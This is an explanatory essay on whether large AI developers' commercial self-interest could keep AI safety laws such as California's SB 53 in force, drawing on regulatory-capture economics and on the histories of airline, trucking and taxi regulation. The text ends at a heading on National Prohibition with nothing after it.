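# Can industry support make AI restrictions last? Large developers, compliance costs and regulatory capture

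## What is the argument that self-interest could make AI restrictions last?

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They compete to release more capable models ahead of one another, but some have also asked governments to regulate that work. In 2025 California's legislature debated SB 53, a bill to place safety duties on these developers. A committee analysis by the California Assembly listed Anthropic among the bill's supporters, while OpenAI lobbied against it. A year later, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, OpenAI asked the state to make the law stricter by requiring companies to monitor their models for serious incidents during training and testing. By then OpenAI had tightened its own controls, at what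 it called "great cost and delays to frontier research."

Firms usually fight rules that cost them money, even after the rules have passed. Some people think the developers' behaviour gives reason to expect something different for AI restrictions, meaning legal duties or bans that limit how companies train, test, release or use models. If a rule costs the largest developers less than it costs their rivals (economists call this "raising rivals' costs"), the firms with the most money to spend on getting rid of it have a reason to defend it. The idea, which is much older than AI, appeals partly because it requires only that developers keep wanting to make money, not that they act out of goodwill.

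### Bootleggers and Baptists

The best-known version of this argument comes from the economist Bruce Yandle, who published it in *Bootleggers and Baptists* in 1983, while he was executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, the US agency for competition and consumer protection. Yandle recalled that when he joined a federal body in 1976 to review proposed regulations, he believed officials wrote expensive rules because nobody had taught them economics. He found that many of them knew quite a bit. He was more surprised that industry representatives did not always oppose the costly rules and occasionally feared that he would succeed in abolishing some.

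He explained this with the laws that shut bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists, whose Protestant denomination preached against drink, lobbied for these laws on principle. Bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, liked the laws because their legal competitors had to close one day a week. The officials in charge were content too, since anyone can see whether a bar is open.

The Baptists supply a public reason for the law, which gives politicians the cover they need to vote for it. The bootleggers quietly supply money. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Yandle put durability at the centre of the theory. He argued that lasting social regulation comes about when both groups demand it, and that neither moral appeals nor campaign contributions are enough on their own. He added that the bootleggers can leave the Baptists to monitor enforcement.

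The two groups want different things from the law, though. Bootleggers, as Yandle put it, "want to limit competition, not intake." They are glad to see liquor shops shut on Sunday but would never support a ban on Sunday drinking, which Baptists might.

Yandle himself called the theory crude. Both essays rely on individual cases, and neither measures how often such coalitions form or how long their rules last compared with other rules.

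The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has applied the scheme to AI, with safety advocates as the Baptists and established AI companies as the bootleggers. It accepts that some people in the industry may share the advocates' fears, but argues that the resulting rules could still favour large firms. SB 53 had a mixed coalition behind it. Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill (Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action), and the California Assembly analysis recorded support from Anthropic and from labour and AI safety groups. R Street itself wants insurers, standards bodies and other private arrangements to govern AI in place of public regulation, and gives the danger of industry influence as one reason.

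### Capture, moats and hollow rules

Regulatory capture means steering rules or regulators towards an industry's interest and away from the public's. The R Street Institute defines it more broadly, as any case where industry steers regulation to its own advantage. This definition omits harm to the public, so it also covers rules that are both profitable for a company and good for the public.

A regulatory moat is a narrower idea, meaning the protection from competition that an established firm gets when its rivals find a rule harder to meet. Darren Kimura, the head of AI Squared, applied the term to OpenAI's request to California. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if the state adopted the new requirements and later extended them to more companies, smaller developers would have to pay for staff, monitoring technology and review committees that OpenAI can more easily afford. Kimura's company specialises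 in AI control systems, so it could find customers among the firms that had to comply. He also thought the requirements might be necessary, and saw no contradiction between that and their acting as a moat.

A rule is durable if it stays in force when attacked, without being repealed, suspended or cut back. It is hollow if it stays in force but changes little of what the regulated firms do. Rules are often both. For example, a road might have a limit of 30 miles an hour where everyone drives at 45 and the police never stop anybody. If drivers complain and the council votes to keep the limit, the rule has proved durable, but it is still hollow because the traffic goes on at 45.

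### California's SB 53

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025. It is the standard example of a frontier safety law, which places safety duties on the developers of the most capable models. The act, available as an unofficial copy in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sorts companies by computing power and revenue. It covers any company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations (elementary calculations), including any later fine-tuning. A covered company is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the serious duties fall on these large developers.

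The act addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight; or a model's escape from the control of its developer or user.

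| Duty | Who has it |
|---|---|
| Publish a basic report with each new model (release date, languages, intended uses, restrictions on use) | Every company above the computing threshold |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Every company above the computing threshold |
| Write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and review it every year | Companies that also exceed $500 million in revenue |
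| Publish summaries of risk assessments with each new model, and state how far outside evaluators took part | Companies that also exceed $500 million in revenue |
| Send the state summaries of the risks from models in internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets | Companies that also exceed $500 million in revenue |

The act also bars companies above the computing threshold from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements are reasonable and made in good faith. These companies also may not retaliate against employees in safety roles who report dangers. Incident reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services and are not made public, but from 2027 the office must publish an anonymised summary each year.

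A large developer that breaks these duties faces a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. For a company just above the revenue threshold, that is 0.2% of a year's revenue. The current text of the section, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, names only large developers, so smaller companies have duties under the act but face no civil penalty under this section. According to the California Assembly analysis, amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million and narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm.

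SB 53 lets each company choose the thresholds at which it will treat a model as dangerous and the precautions it will then take, and holds the company to what it has written. The law sets no level of safety that a model must reach. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes this as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving government the means to check their claims. It presents the approach as a way to gather evidence for later policy, and notes that New York and Illinois have taken up similar frameworks. One of the report's writers has since moved to Anthropic and one of its advisers to OpenAI.

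### Open weights and licences

Whether a rule protects a company from competition depends partly on how its rivals distribute their models. A model's weights are the numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Some developers keep the weights on their own machines and sell access over the internet. Others publish them, as a Chinese company did with DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, and anyone can then download, run and modify these open-weight models. SB 53 treats publishing the weights as deploying the model, so it requires the same reports. Other rules could be much harder for open-weight developers to meet. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* describes recommendations that Governor Gavin Newsom released in November 2026, including that developers of large AI systems should have to demonstrate that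 they can shut their models down in an emergency. An open-weight developer can't shut down copies on other people's computers, so it could not comply if legislators applied the duty to those copies.

Licensing goes further than anything in SB 53. Under a licensing system, a company may not train or release a model until the government grants it a permit, whereas SB 53 lets a developer publish its report on the day of release without official approval. Medicines are the familiar comparison. Yandle observed that drug companies with approved products benefit when consumer groups press the Food and Drug Administration to be cautious about approving new ones, and that holders of permits for approved insecticides benefit when environmental groups oppose making it easier for substitutes to enter the market. He noted that some of those substitutes carried less risk than the products already on sale.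 The November recommendations in California include licences for the auditors who would test AI models, but CalMatters reports no proposal among them to license developers.

### The four premises

The argument from self-interest needs four things to be true:

1. Large developers gain from AI restrictions, because the restrictions cost their rivals more.
2. Developers that gain from a restriction support it.
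3. Their support is enough to keep the restriction in force when somebody attacks it.
4. A restriction that survives in this way still limits what AI companies do.

If all these premises are true, AI restrictions would last and continue to restrict AI even if nobody in the industry cares about safety. But any one of the premises could be false even if the others are true.

Some AI restrictions may not benefit large developers. SB 53 could be one, since it puts its heaviest duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and its preamble lists avoiding burdens on smaller companies behind the frontier among its aims. A competitor below both the revenue and computing-power thresholds has none of the law's duties. Large developers might still support such a law because they believe in it, or because they expect something costlier if they stay out of the debate, a motive the R Street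 Institute also mentions. Their support would then last only as long as that belief or fear.

A developer might also see an advantage in a rule and still oppose it. In a 2025 public letter to Newsom, OpenAI wrote of compliance burdens that "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot." That comes close to describing a barrier that protects large firms from competition, yet OpenAI was pushing for fewer state requirements. A company may value a lead over start-ups less than the freedom to release its own models sooner, or it may hold out for a law that suits it better. Its interest can also change over time. Yandle warned that when technology changes, businesses can find themselves "hamstrung by the very rules that protected them". He gave the example of the telephone monopoly AT&T, whose regulated field had come to offer it less than the newer fields that regulation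 kept it out of.

Industry support may also be sincere and well funded but too weak. A clause in SB 53 makes it give way wherever federal law preempts (displaces) it, so Congress could end the law even if companies in California wanted to keep it. In his 1983 essay, Yandle expected a regulatory bargain to hold until an outside shock upset it, and his possible shocks included changes in agencies, in the legislature and in what the firms themselves want. His theory also requires more than industry self-interest, since the bootleggers, who profit from a regulation, need the Baptists, who support it on moral grounds. Even on alcohol, the coalition did not always win, and Yandle ends the essay by remarking that the saloon is still there and usually open on Sundays.

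The remaining possibility is that industry support keeps a restriction in place but the restriction does little. Willie Morris, in his memoir *North Toward Home* (1967), recalled growing up in Mississippi when it was one of the last states to ban liquor. The bootleggers ran stores that were groceries in name only, with a few tins of sardines on the shelves. They stayed open at all hours and sold liquor to customers of any age. Every so often the state voted on whether to make liquor legal, and the churches handed out bumper stickers urging people to vote dry. Morris remembered three of these stickers on a new Buick driven by the young son of a rich bootlegger.

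An AI law could go the same way, though less dramatically. In SB 53, the legislature found that the major developers had already voluntarily adopted and published safety frameworks. The act's central duty therefore requires those companies to do what they were already doing. How much it restricts them depends on whether they would otherwise have stopped or written looser frameworks.

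## Why would a company want a rule that costs it money, and defend it later?

In 1959 the United States government limited oil imports and gave each refiner a quota. By keeping out cheaper foreign oil, the system came to cost American consumers $5 billion a year or more. The economist George Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), asked why such an influential industry had not requested cash instead, when $2.5 billion would have benefited it just as much. He answered that new firms would have gone into refining to collect the subsidy, and the existing refiners would have had to share it. If the government limits entry or output instead, existing firms keep the gain.

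Stigler concluded that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. He expected every industry with enough political power to try to control entry. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not allowed any new trunk lines since its creation in 1938. In trucking, the number of licensed carriers in operation fell from about 21,000 in 1944 to 16,000 in 1959, even though they hauled far more freight. Truckers were filing more than 5,000 applications a year for new interstate certificates. Stigler treated rules that plainly hurt an industry, such as heavy taxes on whiskey, as exceptions. Readers now associate Stigler's article with regulatory capture, although he never used the phrase in it, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*.

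Stigler argued that voters put up with this because each of them loses so little. The oil quotas cost each American roughly $25 a year, which is hardly enough to make learning about them worthwhile. The refiners had a great deal at stake, and a politician who refused them could expect them to back somebody else at the next election. Stigler thought that an informed public vote on the quotas alone would have rejected them.

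But even a powerful industry doesn't get everything it wants. Small firms have more influence in politics than in the market, and the oil quotas reflected this. The smallest refiners could import 11.4% of the oil they processed each day, and the largest only 3.8%. Sam Peltzman's *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976) turned the idea of a political bargain into a general model. In it, a politician seeking votes can win them from producers by letting prices rise or from consumers by holding prices down. Each successive price increase wins less support from producers and loses more from consumers, so the politician stops somewhere between the competitive price and the monopoly price. The revenue threshold in SB 53 looks like a similar compromise, since it spares small developers most of the law's duties.

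Stigler's own statistical tests gave his theory limited support. He predicted that American states would license an occupation earlier if it had more members and if more of them lived in large cities, but over half of his estimates were not statistically significant. Posner (1974), in *Theories of Economic Regulation*, judged the economists' account of capture the most promising available but found significant weaknesses in the theory and the evidence. ProMarket's *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022) accepted that private interests distort regulation but rejected the conclusion that regulation is always worse than the problem it addresses. Stigler's theory gives a reason to check whether an industry gains from a particular rule, but it does not establish that the industry does.

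### Raising rivals' costs

The Civil Aeronautics Board could turn a new airline away, but safety rules usually let in anyone who complies, so an established firm gains a competitive advantage only if compliance is harder for its rivals. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, worked out when this is profitable.

Salop and Scheffman compared raising rivals' costs with predatory pricing, in which a large firm sells at a loss until its smaller rivals give up. The large firm loses money faster than they do because it sells more, and it may never recover its losses. Raising rivals' costs can be profitable immediately, even if every rival survives. Rivals with higher costs produce less, which allows the large firm to raise its price or take some of their customers. Salop and Scheffman suggested that a compulsory product standard might exclude rivals while costing the dominant firm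 almost nothing. They also cited Oliver Williamson's analysis of an industry-wide wage agreement, which raised the dominant firms' costs by less because they relied more on machinery and less on labour.

A firm that pays something itself gains if, at its existing level of output, the market price rises by more than its own average cost. The size of the price rise depends on how customers and rivals respond. Salop and Scheffman's model gives:

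price rise = c ÷ (1 + ε ÷ ((1 − σ) × η))

Here c is the increase in rivals' cost of producing one more unit, and σ is the dominant firm's share of the market. When the price rises by 1%, customers cut their purchases by ε percent and rivals raise their output by η percent.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rule adds $10 a unit to rivals' costs and $3 a unit to those of a firm with 60% of the market. If ε is 0.4 and η is 1, the price rises by $5 and the firm makes $2 more on each unit it sells. If customers are more willing to go without the product, and ε is 1.6, the price rises by only $2 and the firm loses $1 a unit. The firm has a reason to want the rule only in the first case, even though the rule adds over three times as much to its rivals' unit costs as to its own in both.

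This model covers costs that rise with each unit sold, but many compliance costs are fixed. Writing a safety plan costs a company about the same whether it has a thousand customers or a million. Hviid and Olczak, in *Raising rivals fixed costs*, note that the theoretical literature had traditionally concentrated on variable costs. A fixed cost gives a rival that stays in business no reason to produce less, so it helps the large firm mainly by driving some rivals out of the market and keeping others from entering.

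### A condition for gaining from a rule

For fixed costs, a simpler sum shows what a large firm needs. It gains from a rule if

m·ΔR > F + v·R

F is the fixed yearly cost of complying. R is the firm's total yearly revenue under the rule, and v is any further compliance cost as a share of that revenue. ΔR is the revenue the firm wins from rivals that the rule drives out, and m is the profit margin on it, the share left after the cost of serving the new customers.

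The table uses invented figures for a firm with revenue of $10 billion. Compliance costs a fixed $20 million a year. Without an exemption for small firms, the rule drives out rivals, whose customers then bring the large firm $50 million in revenue at a 50% margin.

| Version of the rule | Profit from rivals' customers | Fixed cost | Cost that grows with revenue | Result for the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
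| Fixed cost only | $25 million | $20 million | none | gains $5 million |
| Fixed cost plus 1% of revenue | $25 million | $20 million | $100 million | loses $95 million |
| Fixed cost only, small firms exempt | none | $20 million | none | loses $20 million |
| Fixed cost plus 1% of revenue, small firms exempt | none | $20 million | $100 million | loses $120 million |

A cost of 1% of revenue does so much damage because the firm pays it on everything it sells but gains only from the customers of the firms that left. To break even, it would need to win $240 million of revenue from those customers. One percent of a year's revenue is less than four days' sales, and the loss from a rule that delays a company's products will probably grow with the company's revenue, so a short delay can easily outweigh the advantage of having fewer small competitors.

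Exempting small firms is enough to turn a large firm's gain from a rule into a loss. The political bargaining that Stigler and Peltzman described tends to produce such exemptions, so a large firm is less likely to get the version of a rule it would profit from.

The calculation also assumes that one firm picks up all the abandoned customers. If three large firms shared the $50 million equally, each would make about $8 million from it and pay $20 million to comply. All three would be worse off, even though each had grown relative to the small firms.

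The condition also omits factors that make the rule more attractive to the large firm. The firm might be able to charge its existing customers more once rivals have gone. It might also worry less about today's small firms than about one of them growing into a major rival. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the rule keeps out a company that would otherwise have taken $1 billion a year of the large firm's revenue. The expected value of ΔR is then $50 million, as in the first row, even if nobody leaves the market now. Executives who expect such a rival could sincerely think the rule is worth its cost, and outsiders looking only at present revenues could not tell why.

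### Did firms gain in practice?

The best-known attempt to find such gains is Maloney and McCormick's *A Positive Theory of Environmental Quality Regulation* (1982). One of their cases was a limit on cotton dust, which causes a lung disease in textile workers. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) brought the standard into effect in 1980, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 1981. According to Feroz, Haag and Raab's *Economic Consequences of OSHA Cotton Dust Regulation* (1995), Maloney and McCormick examined the monthly share returns of 14 textile firms over twelve months. The shares did better than predicted from movements in the wider market, as though investors expected the rule to raise the firms' profits.

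Hughes, Magat and Ricks (1986), in *The Economic Consequences of the OSHA Cotton Dust Standards*, studied the same episode with a finer method and reached a different conclusion. They used daily returns and followed seventeen events in the making of the standard. No single event moved share prices significantly. Taking the events together, they concluded that investors had expected the standard to harm the industry or make no difference to it, and they found no advantage for larger cotton firms. Feroz and colleagues report this result more starkly, as a fall of about 23% in the market value of cotton firms. Either way, the earlier favourable result, from 14 firms in a single year, is weak support for the claim that the rule was profitable.

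Feroz and colleagues studied efficiency rather than share prices. They measured how much revenue textile and clothing firms obtained from their assets, capital and spending, allowing for competition from imports. The firms that survived became more efficient after 1981, and large ones did better than small ones. The researchers' explanation is that the standard pushed firms to buy modern machinery, which also cut their running costs. If so, this is another way a rule can cost less than firms feared. But the number of firms was already falling before the standard took effect, and the study compares the industry only with its own past. Some of the improvement could have come from the closure of weaker firms that would have shut anyway.

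A wider study, *Predation through Regulation* (Bartel and Thomas, 1985), examined workplace safety and pollution rules in American manufacturing industries from 1974 to 1978. It separated two ways in which a rule can favour some firms. Compliance may be cheaper for them, for instance because a large plant can spread the cost over more output, or the authorities may treat them more leniently. OSHA enforced its rules more intensively, per worker, against small firms, and pollution law set tighter standards for new plants than for old ones. An established firm can therefore gain an advantage from a rule even if it can comply no more cheaply than a newcomer.

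Bartel and Thomas concluded that large, unionised firms in the North and Midwest were gaining wealth at the expense of small, non-union firms in the South and West. Their evidence is stronger for wages than for profits. As the average workplace in an industry got bigger, the estimated effect of regulation on pay went from negative to positive. The estimated effect on profits was least negative at about 200 workers per site, but it was below zero at every workplace size they tabulated, with union membership and region held at their averages. They suggested that workers might have received most of the gains, and warned that their profit data were poor.

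Those profit figures suggest a gap in the argument from self-interest. A large firm that loses less than its smaller rivals gains an advantage over them, but it still loses money. It would be better off without the rule unless the advantage eventually brings in more than the rule costs.

### Backing a mild rule to avoid a harsh one

A firm may have a reason to support a rule that brings it no customers. Fred McChesney, in *Rent Extraction and Rent Creation in the Economic Theory of Regulation* (1987), argued that economists had paid too little attention to what politicians can gain by making threats. In Stigler's theory, an industry pays politicians for a favour. McChesney observed that an industry will also pay politicians to leave it alone, so a politician can profit by proposing a damaging law and then dropping it.

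McChesney was mainly interested in what politicians receive, but the same reasoning can explain why a firm would endorse a mild law if doing so takes away the demand for a severe one. Suppose a company sees a 40% chance of a law that would cost it $200 million a year, an expected annual cost of $80 million. A milder law would cost $20 million a year and leave a 10% chance that the severe one replaces it, reducing the expected cost to $38 million. The company should back the mild law even if every competitor can comply just as cheaply.

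Supporting a rule for fear of something worse can look the same from outside as trying to burden rivals, but the two motives should lead to different lobbying. A company that wants to burden its rivals has reason to oppose exemptions for small firms, while one that fears something worse has no particular reason to care about exemptions and may welcome them if they help the bill pass. Support based on fear is also likely to weaken once the threat has gone, whereas a company that profits from its rivals' costs will want those costs to continue.

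### Why a firm may defend a rule it once opposed

A firm that gains from a restriction at first may keep supporting it even after competition has used up the gain. Tullock (1975) explained why in *The Transitional Gains Trap*. The first people to enjoy a protected position make a real profit. Later arrivals have to buy their way in at a price that already includes the value of the protection, so they earn no more than they would elsewhere. If the government then ends the scheme, they lose what they paid.

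Taxi permits are a standard example. Say that a permit lets its owner earn an extra $50,000 a year because the city limits the number of taxis. If investors expect a return of 5%, the permit will sell for about $1 million. The buyer earns an ordinary return and might honestly deny getting any special favour from the city, but would be ruined if the city let anybody drive a taxi. Kay (2004) argued in *Nobody wins when there are too few taxis* that this was why New York could not deregulate its cabs. He thought announcing a gradual phase-out would not solve the problem, since nobody wants to buy an asset that is certain to lose its value. When Dublin ran short of taxis, it gave new licences to established operators, who could sell them to newcomers. Kay thought this eased the problem without removing it.

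In *Transitional gains and rent extraction*, Holcombe (2019) describes the trap as arising when the value of the protection becomes part of the price of an asset people need to receive it. Frontier safety laws such as SB 53 do not create such an asset, because a developer cannot sell its compliance to someone else. The nearest equivalent would be the developer's own shares, if investors paid more for them because they believed the law was holding competitors back. The trap could be much stronger under a licensing system, because the value of a licence would depend directly on how few companies had one, and whoever bought a licensed company would have paid for that scarcity.

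*Transitional Gains and Transfers* (Tullock 1986) describes a partly contrary case. The first graduates of South Carolina's state university benefited from holding a rare degree, and the benefit shrank as more people obtained one. Closing the university would have hurt the students still enrolled, but over the years it would have made the existing graduates' degrees scarcer and more valuable. Companies that already had an AI licence would be in the graduates' position if the government stopped issuing new ones. They would probably defend the licence requirement and welcome an end to new licences.

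Money that a company has already spent on compliance can have a similar effect. The company can't get that money back whether or not the rule stays, so the spending is no reason in itself to keep the rule. But it leaves the company with less still to spend than a competitor that hasn't started. In another invented example, a rule requires a monitoring system that costs $60 million to build and $5 million a year to run. The company expects the rule to last eight years and to be worth $10 million a year to it by discouraging competitors.

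| | Value of protection over eight years | Building the system | Running the system for eight years | Result of having the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the company builds | $80 million | $60 million | $40 million | loses $20 million |
| After the company has built | $80 million | already paid | $40 million | gains $40 million |

The company opposes the rule while legislators are debating it and defends it once the system is running, without having changed its mind, because a new competitor still has to spend $60 million. But if the system cost $15 million a year to run, the company would want the rule repealed even after building the system, since it would pay $120 million over the eight years for protection worth $80 million. Rules with mostly upfront costs are therefore the most likely to gain the support of former opponents.

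The company may also fear what would replace the rule. If the rule gave it no protection, repeal would save it $40 million in running costs. But if repeal also brought an even chance of a new law requiring a different system that cost $100 million, the expected loss would be $50 million, more than the saving, so the company would do better to keep the old rule. It might prefer the old rule even if the expected costs were equal, because it can plan around a law it already knows. A similar motive can lead a firm to back a mild rule in the first place, but here the firm already has a working system to lose.

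In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), the political scientist Eric Patashnik studied what happens to major American reforms after they pass. The tax reform of 1986 closed many special tax breaks, but later Congresses added new ones. Airline deregulation, passed in 1978, fared better. Congress abolished the Civil Aeronautics Board, and the airlines rebuilt their businesses around open competition. Patashnik argued that a reform is more likely to last if it breaks up the institutions through which opponents could undo it, and if it leads firms to make investments that depend on it.

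Most of the reforms he studied took advantages away from organised interests, so they don't show whether a rule lasts when incumbents wanted it from the start, though they do show that a law can gain defenders after it passes. Airline deregulation shows a limit to Tullock's argument. The board had protected the established airlines for forty years, and Congress ended that protection even though they had plenty to lose.

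### What ends the support

A company that defends a rule for these reasons will go on doing so only while the reasons hold.

| Support tends to last while | Support tends to end when |
|---|---|
| Competitors must still pay costs that the company has already paid | Competitors can reach the same customers without coming under the rule |
| Staying compliant is cheap | The rule gets stricter, or its cost grows with the company's revenue |
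| Repeal would probably bring a worse rule | The threat of a worse rule fades |
| The company earns most of its profit in the protected market | New technology makes another market more valuable |
| The large companies face similar costs | The rule favours some large companies over others |

New technology doesn't always weaken support straight away. When trucks began to take long-distance freight from the American railways, the railways tried to have them restricted too. By the early 1930s every state limited the size and weight of trucks. Texas and Louisiana allowed a payload of 14,000 pounds for a truck that served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and could therefore compete with the trains. Stigler compared the limits on four-wheeled trucks across 48 states. He found them stricter where railway journeys were short, because trucks were a greater threat there,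 and looser where many farmers owned trucks or the roads were good. These three factors accounted for about half of the variation between states. The railways had influence, but so did farmers who wanted heavier trucks.

Taxi owners had less success against ride-hailing apps, whose drivers did not need the permits. New York permits had peaked at $1.2 million. According to The Troy Messenger's *The unintended consequences of Uber*, the apps then drove fares down to what they would have been without regulation. The city's limit on taxis lost its value without being repealed. An incumbent in this position can ask the government to extend the rule to the new competitors. If that fails, the incumbent is left paying for a rule that no longer protects it and has a reason to favor repeal. An incumbent may also want to enter the newer market, as AT&T did in Yandle's example.

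A rule can also become too expensive for a company as it grows, even if the wording stays the same. Suppose the invented firm that made $25 million from its rivals' customers and paid $20 million in fixed costs also had to pay 0.01% of its revenue. At $10 billion in revenue, the extra cost would be $1 million and the firm would still gain $4 million. At $50 billion it would break even, and at $100 billion it would lose $5 million. A fast-growing company could therefore come to oppose a law it once supported, unless the revenue it won from excluded rivals also grew.

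Large companies may also fail to defend a rule that benefits all of them. If four companies each gain $5 million from a law and a campaign to save it costs $8 million, the campaign is worthwhile for the group but not for any one company, and each may wait for the others to pay. Stigler guessed that concentrated industries organize such campaigns more easily because there are fewer firms to persuade. Frontier AI has only a few large developers, which should help, but some publish their model weights and others do not, and a rule such as the shutdown duty recommended to Governor Newsom could set the two groups against each other.

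## In other industries, did rules backed by incumbents last?

Industry support has not always been enough to keep a rule in force. American airlines once needed a federal board's permission to open a new route. They had wanted that system, and most of the big ones fought to keep it, but Congress ended it in 1978 and did much the same for trucking two years later. Some rules backed by other incumbents have lasted, though DuPont ended up with stricter rules than it had asked for.

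### Airlines and trucking

In the early 1930s many small American airlines were competing for passengers and government mail contracts. *How Airline Markets Work…or Do They?* (Borenstein and Rose, 2014) describes the law that followed in 1938 as a success for the industry, which obtained protection from competition under what became the Civil Aeronautics Board. The board let sixteen national airlines keep their existing routes. An airline that wanted to fly a competitor's route had to show that it would not harm the competitor. By 1958, 23 of the hundred largest city-to-city routes had a single airline carrying at least 90% of the traffic, and another 57 had two airlines carrying that share between them.

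The board had no power over flights that stayed inside one state, so economists could compare their fares with regulated ones. In 1974 Pacific Southwest Airlines charged $18.75 to fly the 338 miles between San Francisco and Los Angeles, while a federally regulated airline charged $41.67 for the 399 miles between Boston and Washington. Senator Edward Kennedy held hearings on such differences in 1975. Bailey writes in *Air Transportation Deregulation* that the airlines' trade association could account for only about $6 of a gap that was $20 to $30 on most routes. She later helped dismantle the system as a member of the board, so she was not a neutral observer.

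The major airlines and their unions opposed reform, and small towns worried about losing subsidised flights. But in 1977 the economist Alfred Kahn took over the board and began to allow discounts and new routes under the existing law. *Economic Deregulation in the United States*, from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes the regulated firms' resistance as broad at first. It weakened once they saw that the agencies would probably deregulate whether or not Congress acted, though the unions held out longest. There was little popular demand for deregulation, although passengers stood to gain most.

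Bailey reports an estimate that fares in 2005 were about 30% lower than the board's old formula would have made them, a benefit to passengers of about $28 billion that year. Common Dreams' *Airline Deregulation* (2013) disputes this kind of claim, citing a 1990 study which found that fares, adjusted for energy prices, fell faster in the ten years before 1978 than in the ten years after. The 30% figure depends on the assumption that the board would have kept its formula. The California fares don't depend on that assumption, and they suggest that regulation was keeping prices up, but they come from only a few routes.

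The truckers' trade association opposed federal regulation of trucking until the mid-1930s, according to the Cato Institute's *Motor Carrier Deregulation*. It changed sides after the Supreme Court struck down a law that had let truckers write their own rules against competition. Under the Motor Carrier Act of 1935, existing truckers could claim permits for the work they already did, while newcomers had to apply to the Interstate Commerce Commission and had almost no chance if an established trucker objected. Thomas Gale Moore, a former economic adviser to President Reagan, wrote for Econlib that by the 1970s the right to carry certain goods on certain routes was selling for hundreds of thousands of dollars. The commission regulated the hauling of cooked poultry but not fresh poultry, and hauling cooked poultry cost nearly 50% more.

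The American Trucking Associations and the Teamsters, the drivers' union, strongly opposed deregulation. But Presidents Ford and Carter had already appointed commissioners who wanted competition, so Congress passed the 1980 act partly to limit how far the commission would go on its own. Full-truckload rates fell about 25% after inflation between 1977 and 1982. By 1990 there were more than 40,000 licensed carriers, over twice as many as in 1980. Truckers who had paid for operating rights were caught in Tullock's trap, because those rights were now worth almost nothing.

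Sam Peltzman, whose model of political bargaining had helped explain why such rules existed, tried in 1989 to explain why they had ended. According to Brookings' *Summary of the Papers* (1989), he argued that the airlines could not compete on price, so they competed by flying more often with emptier planes. The share of seats they filled fell from 63% in the 1950s to 48% by the early 1970s. Regulation had once brought the companies and their employees an extra return of about 10% of revenue. This competition eroded that return, so on his account the airlines had little left to defend.

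Peltzman admitted that trucking did not fit his theory. Unionised truck workers were earning a premium of more than 30%, and it was still growing when Congress deregulated the industry. Roger Noll and Michael Levine, two critics at the same meeting, said airlines did not fit either, arguing that the gains from airline regulation were rising. If they were right, Congress took away something valuable from a well-organised industry. McDonnell's *What caused airline deregulation* summarises an older history by Martha Derthick and Paul Quirk, which credits deregulation to politicians who used hearings and oversight to expose regulators' protectionism. That seems to explain trucking better than Peltzman's theory does, and to explain airlines at least in part.

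Some transport firms wanted deregulation. Federal Express could fly only planes with a payload of no more than 7,500 pounds, so on busy routes it had to send several at once. It joined the other cargo airlines in asking for reform, and Congress deregulated air cargo in 1977, a year before passenger services. The railways also came to favour deregulation after a string of bankruptcies in the early 1970s. *Planes, Trains, and . . . Trucks* concludes that industry self-interest explains the deregulation of air cargo and rail but not that of passenger airlines or trucking.

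Truckers did much better at the state level. *The economic theory of regulation and trucking deregulation* (Teske, Best and Mintrom, 1994) used data from all fifty states and argued that, a decade after the federal reform, truckers still had most state regulators on their side. Many states kept the old kind of controls on trucking within their borders. Congress then displaced most of those controls with a preemption law in 1994, and the truckers' influence over the states did not help them stop it.

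### Taxi medallions

New York has limited the number of its taxis since 1937. The number of medallions, or taxi permits, stayed at 13,587 from 2014 to 2018, according to *New York Taxi Medallions* by the economic consultancy Fideres. The average price of a medallion rose from $200,000 in 2002 to more than $1 million in 2014, then fell to $335,000 by June 2019.

In *A Tale of Two Cities*, Bagchi found that by 2016 taxi medallion prices had fallen from their peaks by about 50% in New York and 80% in Chicago. Prices were lower when more people used the ride-hailing apps Uber and Lyft. They were also lower when interest rates were higher, as one would expect of an asset that people buy with borrowed money.

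Ride-hailing was probably not the only cause of the collapse in taxi medallion prices. An investigation by Brian Rosenthal for the New York Times found that a few industry leaders had artificially pushed prices up for more than a decade. One driver who made about $30,000 a year signed a contract requiring him to pay $1.7 million. Many lenders and other industry veterans told the newspaper that prices would have collapsed even without ride-hailing, according to a passage quoted by the blogger Brandon Donnelly. Fideres also notes that drivers' incomes did not rise while medallion prices increased fivefold.

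So the fall from $1 million overstates how much value the apps destroyed. The price in 2019 was still higher than in 2002, before the bubble, presumably because only yellow cabs could pick up people who hailed them anywhere on the street. The limit on taxis still had some value for taxi owners, but it no longer did much to restrict the number of cars carrying paying passengers in New York. The city tried to regain some control in August 2018 by capping new licences for ride-hailing cars, but by then tens of thousands were already on the road.

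### National Prohibition

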